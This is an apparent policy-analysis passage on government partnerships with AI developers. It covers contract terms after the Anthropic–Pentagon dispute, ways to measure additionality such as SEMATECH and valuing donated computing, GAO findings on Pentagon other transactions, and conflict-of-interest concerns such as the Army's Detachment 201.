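The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) argues that Anthropic and the Pentagon should have settled control, access and dispute resolution before their first contract. It says agencies should hold the "operational keys" to their AI systems, and promotes one developer, Cohere, as the model to follow. Settling these terms early is good advice, but Anthropic's restrictions were already in its usage policy when the Pentagon started using Claude, and the dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to change them.

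One of the most important terms sets who may change the model and when. An agency that keeps a fixed copy knows which version it is using, but that version soon becomes outdated, and the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". A company that can update the model at any time can fix a security flaw within hours, but it can also change how the model answers without the agency noticing.

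A reasonable compromise would let the agency test each new version and decide when to adopt it, while keeping the old one available for several months. The company would list any changes to what the model refuses to do. Urgent security fixes could go through a faster process. Some agencies may also want a copy of the weights that they can run if the supplier leaves. However, each copy gives thieves another target, and a frontier developer will charge a great deal for one or refuse to provide it.

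Using several suppliers is the most direct way to reduce the agency's dependence. In the first example, suppose the agency spends another $10 million to keep a second model ready, which cuts the cost of switching from $50 million to $15 million. If the first company then raises its fees by nearly $15 million, the agency still comes out about $15 million ahead instead of losing $10 million. This works only if the second model is good enough, and it does not help if all the suppliers insist on the same limit.

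Notice periods protect both sides. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth's ultimatum, while the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. The 30 days' notice in the Energy Department's sample agreement may be enough for a research project but is far too short for a system that people use every day. A contract could require six months' notice and keep the existing price and use limits in force during that time. The government would then have time to switch to another system, and the company would not have to accept new uses before the contract ended.

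The parties also need a quicker way to settle disagreements than going to court. Anthropic's cases have taken nine months and still have no final ruling. The Energy Department's internal appeals are quicker but hardly neutral. A small panel with security clearances, including a technical expert whom both sides accept, could decide within two weeks whether a model had met a test or whether the contract allowed a particular use.

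Governments are unlikely to let such a panel decide whether a military operation goes ahead, and they should not have to. The panel could instead decide who pays, whether the company may withdraw from a particular use, and how service continues during the dispute. Even this limited role would have helped with the question that the Anthropic executive reportedly asked a contractor. If each side had had a named contact and there had been a rule for raising concerns, a clarification might have settled the matter.

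Van Lier's proposed flexible contracts would go further and build the whole agreement around such procedures. These "formal-relational contracts" also record the two sides' shared aims and the principles they will follow. The approach draws on work in areas including complex defence procurement and homelessness prevention. It suits AI because neither side can predict what a model will be able to do in two years.

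He acknowledges that it would not solve everything, since suppliers usually know much more about the technology than public buyers do, and qualities such as fairness are hard to specify. Vague principles could also give the stronger partner more room for hold-up. The Pentagon and Anthropic already had much of what a relational contract tries to create, including months of polite negotiation between senior people. Their talks still failed because they disagreed about two uses that the Pentagon was unwilling to exclude.

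Relational terms are therefore likely to work best where the two sides want the same result but are unsure how to achieve it, as with the nuclear-risk classifier. If they already disagree about certain uses, a short list of excluded uses and an agreed way to end the partnership would probably work better.

A contract with one agency cannot stop another department from using its own powers. An agency could promise not to ask for penalties if the company refuses new terms, and the White House could make the same promise for the whole government, but a later official could break either promise. Congress could offer better protection by changing the 2018 law so that a finding of supply-chain risk requires evidence of deception or intent to cause harm. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, but it would need such evidence to use this law to keep other contractors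 from using the company's products.

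## Checking whether a partnership worked and for whom

A partnership can run for years without a dispute and still change nothing. If a company would have built the same tool for its own customers, the government has given up money, data or staff time for something it could have had anyway. Economists call the part of a result that would not have happened without the partnership "additionality". Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done.

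### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The easiest evidence to get is the company's own plan for the work, but an agency has to collect it before the deal. It can ask how many researchers and how much computing power the company had already assigned, and when it expected to finish. A company has a reason to understate its plans, because a low starting point makes the partnership look more effective. The agency should ask for documents that the company wrote before negotiations began, such as an approved budget. If the company considers them too sensitive, an independent auditor could read them and report only the relevant numbers.

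Plans change, so the agency also needs a comparison. Suppose a developer had 10 researchers working on software security before a partnership and 25 two years later. Over the same period, a similar developer with no partnership went from 10 to 18 because its customers were worried about hackers. If both companies would have grown equally without the deal, the partnership added about seven researchers, not 15. This method is called difference in differences.

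That assumption is weak for frontier developers, because there are few of them and most of the largest American ones already work with the government. A programme with many small projects allows a much better comparison. The Energy Department, for example, turned down thousands of proposals for the Genesis Mission. If it kept the reviewers' scores, it could compare how teams just above and just below the cutoff fared, as Howell and colleagues did with Air Force awards. In future rounds, it could ask every applicant to agree to a short yearly survey, since rejected teams have little reason to answer questions later.

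The agency should also check whether the partnership took staff from the company's other work. If a developer puts 15 researchers on a government safety project but takes 10 of them from another safety project, the public has gained the work of five.

Finally, the agency can check what continues after its support ends, such as whether the company still maintains the tool and whether anyone pays to use it. If the tool survives, the partnership may have started something valuable, or the company might have built it without help. If the project stops as soon as the funding ends, it probably would not have happened without the partnership, but perhaps nobody else valued it. The company's original plan can help the agency tell which explanation is right.

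### What SEMATECH did to private research

SEMATECH shows how hard it is to interpret even a careful comparison. Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed this research consortium in 1987, when Japanese competitors were taking their customers. The Defense Department paid almost half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. The members sent engineers to a shared facility in Texas to improve manufacturing methods, and they could still do their own research.

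Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members with non-members, using data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 companies, including six of the original members. Members already spent more on research before SEMATECH existed, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and industry-wide changes.

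SEMATECH membership reduced a company's research spending, including its payments to SEMATECH, by an estimated 1.4 percent of its sales. The reduction totaled about $300 million a year across the six members in the data.

A fall in research spending could mean that members were duplicating less work, rather than that the partnership had failed. If 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, they spend $140 million in total. A shared laboratory could test it once for $10 million and give everyone the results. Irwin and Klenow thought this was the more likely explanation. They argued that it didn't justify a subsidy, because companies already benefit from sharing costs. A subsidy would make more sense if SEMATECH had persuaded members to fund research that also helped their competitors, but then their spending should have risen.

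A less flattering explanation is that members let taxpayers pay for research they would otherwise have funded themselves. This cannot explain the whole estimated fall, because $300 million is three times what the government contributed each year. It could explain some of the fall, or most of it if the true figure was much smaller.

The true fall in members' research spending may well have been smaller. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. One published estimate of a fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Another, of 1.53 points, held up. They then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the result still depended on which companies and years they included. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this does not show whether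 the subsidy was justified.

Flamm and Wang also pointed out that sharing can increase research. As an invented example, suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can spend $50 million on their own product, worth $100 million. Alone, each would spend $110 million to earn $100 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and both go ahead.

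Flamm and Wang consider the fact that companies kept paying for SEMATECH the most certain evidence of its value. After the public subsidy ended in 1996, the members contributed more than they had before. This is good evidence that the consortium was worth its cost to those companies, although three others had left by 1993. It is much weaker evidence that taxpayers needed to pay for the early years. The subsidy may have persuaded suspicious rivals to try working together, or they may have been ready to do so anyway.

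An agency that brings AI developers together on a project should not judge it by their total research spending. If five developers share one good test for dangerous biological knowledge, they may spend less and still make their models safer. The agency should ask whether the shared test is better than the ones they had before, and what the developers did with the staff it freed up.

### Putting a value on donated computing

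In-kind contributions create a different problem, because one donation can have several values. Suppose a company offers researchers cloud credits with a list price of $100 million. Providing all that computing would cost the company $40 million, and the researchers use only half the credits before they expire.

| What someone wants to know | Best figure |
|---|---|
| How much did the company promise? | $100 million at list price |
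| How much did researchers receive? | $50 million at list price |
| What did it cost the company? | About $20 million, or up to $40 million if it kept the unused capacity free |
| What did the government save, if it would otherwise have bought the same computing at a 30 percent discount? | $35 million |

The donation could cost the company as much as $50 million in lost revenue if it turned away customers who would have paid the list price, or little more than the price of the electricity if its machines would otherwise have been idle.

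None of these figures measures how much research happened only because of the credits. Some researchers would have bought computing with their grants, so the credits let them spend that money on something else. Others could not have done their research without the credits. The agency can ask applicants what they would do if refused, and later check what the applicants it refused actually did.

It should also find out why half the credits expired. If researchers had no engineer who could move their software to the company's machines, $1 million for engineers might produce more science than another $20 million of credits.

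The choice of figure changes how much a company spends when it must cover part of a project's cost. On a $24 million project with a 20 percent cost share, the company owes $4.8 million. If the agency accepts these credits at list price, the company can meet that obligation at a cost of $1.92 million. The agreement should state how the agency will value credits and count only those that researchers use. Applying the same rule to announced totals, such as the Genesis Mission's $800 million, would make them easier to interpret.

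### What the Pentagon knows about its other transactions

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Defense Department cannot say how often its prototypes lead to production, even though other transactions with milestones should be easier to evaluate, since each payment is supposed to follow a result.

The department committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, 90 percent of it for prototypes. The yearly total rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. These figures are obligations, meaning money the department has legally committed, and they can be far below the ceilings reported in the news. The Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets originally had a ceiling of $21.9 billion, but the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

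The department reliably records when a prototype leads to a production OT, but not when it leads to an ordinary contract, so officials collect that information by hand. For 2023, they reported 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven were ordinary production contracts. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form.

The department also doesn't know how much money reaches the nontraditional companies that OTs are meant to attract. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which at least one such company played a significant part, but a traditional contractor may have received most of it. Roughly half of the prototype money goes through consortia, whose managers distribute work among the members. In 16 percent of the consortium records that GAO checked for 2023 and 2024, the department had listed the manager instead of the company that did the work.

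The available figures on production are only a rough guide. GAO examined 18 weapon projects, which it did not choose to represent all OTs.

| Path from prototype to use | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts for more development, then production | 10 |
| Direct move to production without a new competition | 2 |
| Delivery through a series of prototype agreements | 2 |
| Undecided or cancelled | 4 |

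Most of the ten had not yet reached production. Officials often preferred ordinary contracts for production because they could see more of the company's costs, which suggests that the flexibility of an OT is most useful early on.

GAO noted that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, made 450 prototype awards between 2016 and 2023, and that 51 percent of the completed prototypes went into production. The 51 percent is the unit's own figure, and it leaves out prototypes that companies never completed. The unit had not set performance goals, so it is hard to know whether that rate is good.

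Reaching production is an imperfect measure of success. Microsoft's headset reached production but then had hardware and software problems, and the Army decided to hold a new competition. Cancelling a project can also be the right result, though an office that wants a high share of its projects to reach production might keep funding one that should end. The Army ended work on a long-range howitzer after tests showed that its gun could not withstand repeated firing.

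The same weakness affects ordinary purchases of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from the purchases. In some cases, companies offered a tool before the agency had stated a need for one. Such an offer can introduce officials to a useful tool they had not considered, but it leaves them with no target to judge it by. An agency could avoid this by recording, before it tries the tool, how long the task takes and how many mistakes staff make.

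All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons. The Defense Department also agreed to improve its records on OTs, but GAO lists both of its recommendations as open.

### Signs of favouritism and capture

A successful partnership can still favour larger companies over smaller ones. SEMATECH charged each member 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in semiconductor sales would have paid 5 percent, while one with $10 billion would have paid 0.15 percent. According to Irwin and Klenow, executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers. Larger members were also thought to have more influence over the research.

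Taxpayers paid for almost half of SEMATECH, but equipment makers that developed products with its help initially had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. The consortium suspended that rule in 1991 after strong criticism. Such a rule could arise without corruption because the founding companies had good reasons to want rules that suited them, and companies outside the consortium had little say.

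Outsiders can look for similar problems by checking who was invited and whether the terms are public. The unpublished framework for testing AI models does badly on both counts. An agency can reduce suspicion by publishing its criteria, which companies it invited and which it rejected.

Concentration of money is weaker evidence. Ten organisations received 57 percent of the Pentagon's OT money in 2021–24, but four of them were consortium managers that passed most of their share on to members. An investigator would need to know which members received that money.

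Staff who move between an agency and a company can create conflicts of interest too. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may be reluctant to find that the company missed a milestone, and an engineer on loan from a company may recommend the product she knows best. Banning these moves would do more harm than good, because agencies badly need people who understand frontier AI, and most of those people have worked for a developer. It would be better to disclose the moves and to stop officials from joining a company for a year or two after they approve payments to it.

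Giving an official role to an executive who still works for a supplier is harder to defend. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) described them as senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects". Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that they would not step back from business dealings with the Defense Department, and that the Army had not explained exactly what they would do.

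The Army added three more members in June 2026, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. The Next Web reported concerns that members have conflicts of interest, because their companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts.

The Army gets advice from people it could not normally afford to hire, and there is no public evidence that any of them has used the role to win a contract. The risk is that advisers who hear which Army systems are failing have a good idea of what the Army will want to buy next, and they cannot forget it when their companies plan products. This conflict is the reverse of the one a government faces when it owns shares in a company, because here people with a stake in a company help to shape public decisions.

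The Army could keep most of the benefit by publishing each adviser's projects and keeping advisers away from areas where their companies sell. It could also recruit more people who have left the industry.

### When a small circle makes sense

Officials can reasonably reply to demands for openness that more participants mean more leaks. In 2021, the Pentagon's inspector general audited OTs with consortia, some of which have more than 1,000 members. Washington Technology's *Spending through OTAs lack of guidance, data, IG finds* (2021) reports that officials had relied on the consortium managers to vet members, and had checked the security risk of each project separately without considering what a member could learn from all of them together. A partnership about model theft or nuclear weapons would be much safer with three carefully vetted companies than with a large consortium.

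Working with a small group of companies can also be faster. Space Force officials told GAO that a simpler selection process for one OT had cut two or three months from an expected five. An agency that has to test a model before its release next month can't take half a year to compare bidders.

Neither argument usually justifies hiding who is taking part, what the government is paying or why it chose those companies. The audit also shows that an arrangement can be closed to the public without being secure. Federal News Network called consortium OTs "something of a black box" to outsiders, and the inspector general found that the Pentagon itself did not clearly understand its spending on them.

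An agency that needs secrecy could publish the participants and payments, and let cleared auditors see the rest. If it chose a small group of companies to save time, it could set a date for admitting others. Six months would give it time to deal with an emergency without letting the first members turn a head start into a permanent advantage.

### A short checklist of warning signs

- Officials report a ceiling as if they had spent it. Ask how much they have obligated and how much they have paid.
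- A year after the two sides signed an MOU, they have made no further agreement and named no project. The cooperation may exist only in the press release.
- The milestones count meetings, briefings or user accounts. Ask what scientists or soldiers can do now that they could not do before.
- Nobody can name the person with the authority to stop the project. A weak project can then continue for years because ending it is nobody's job.
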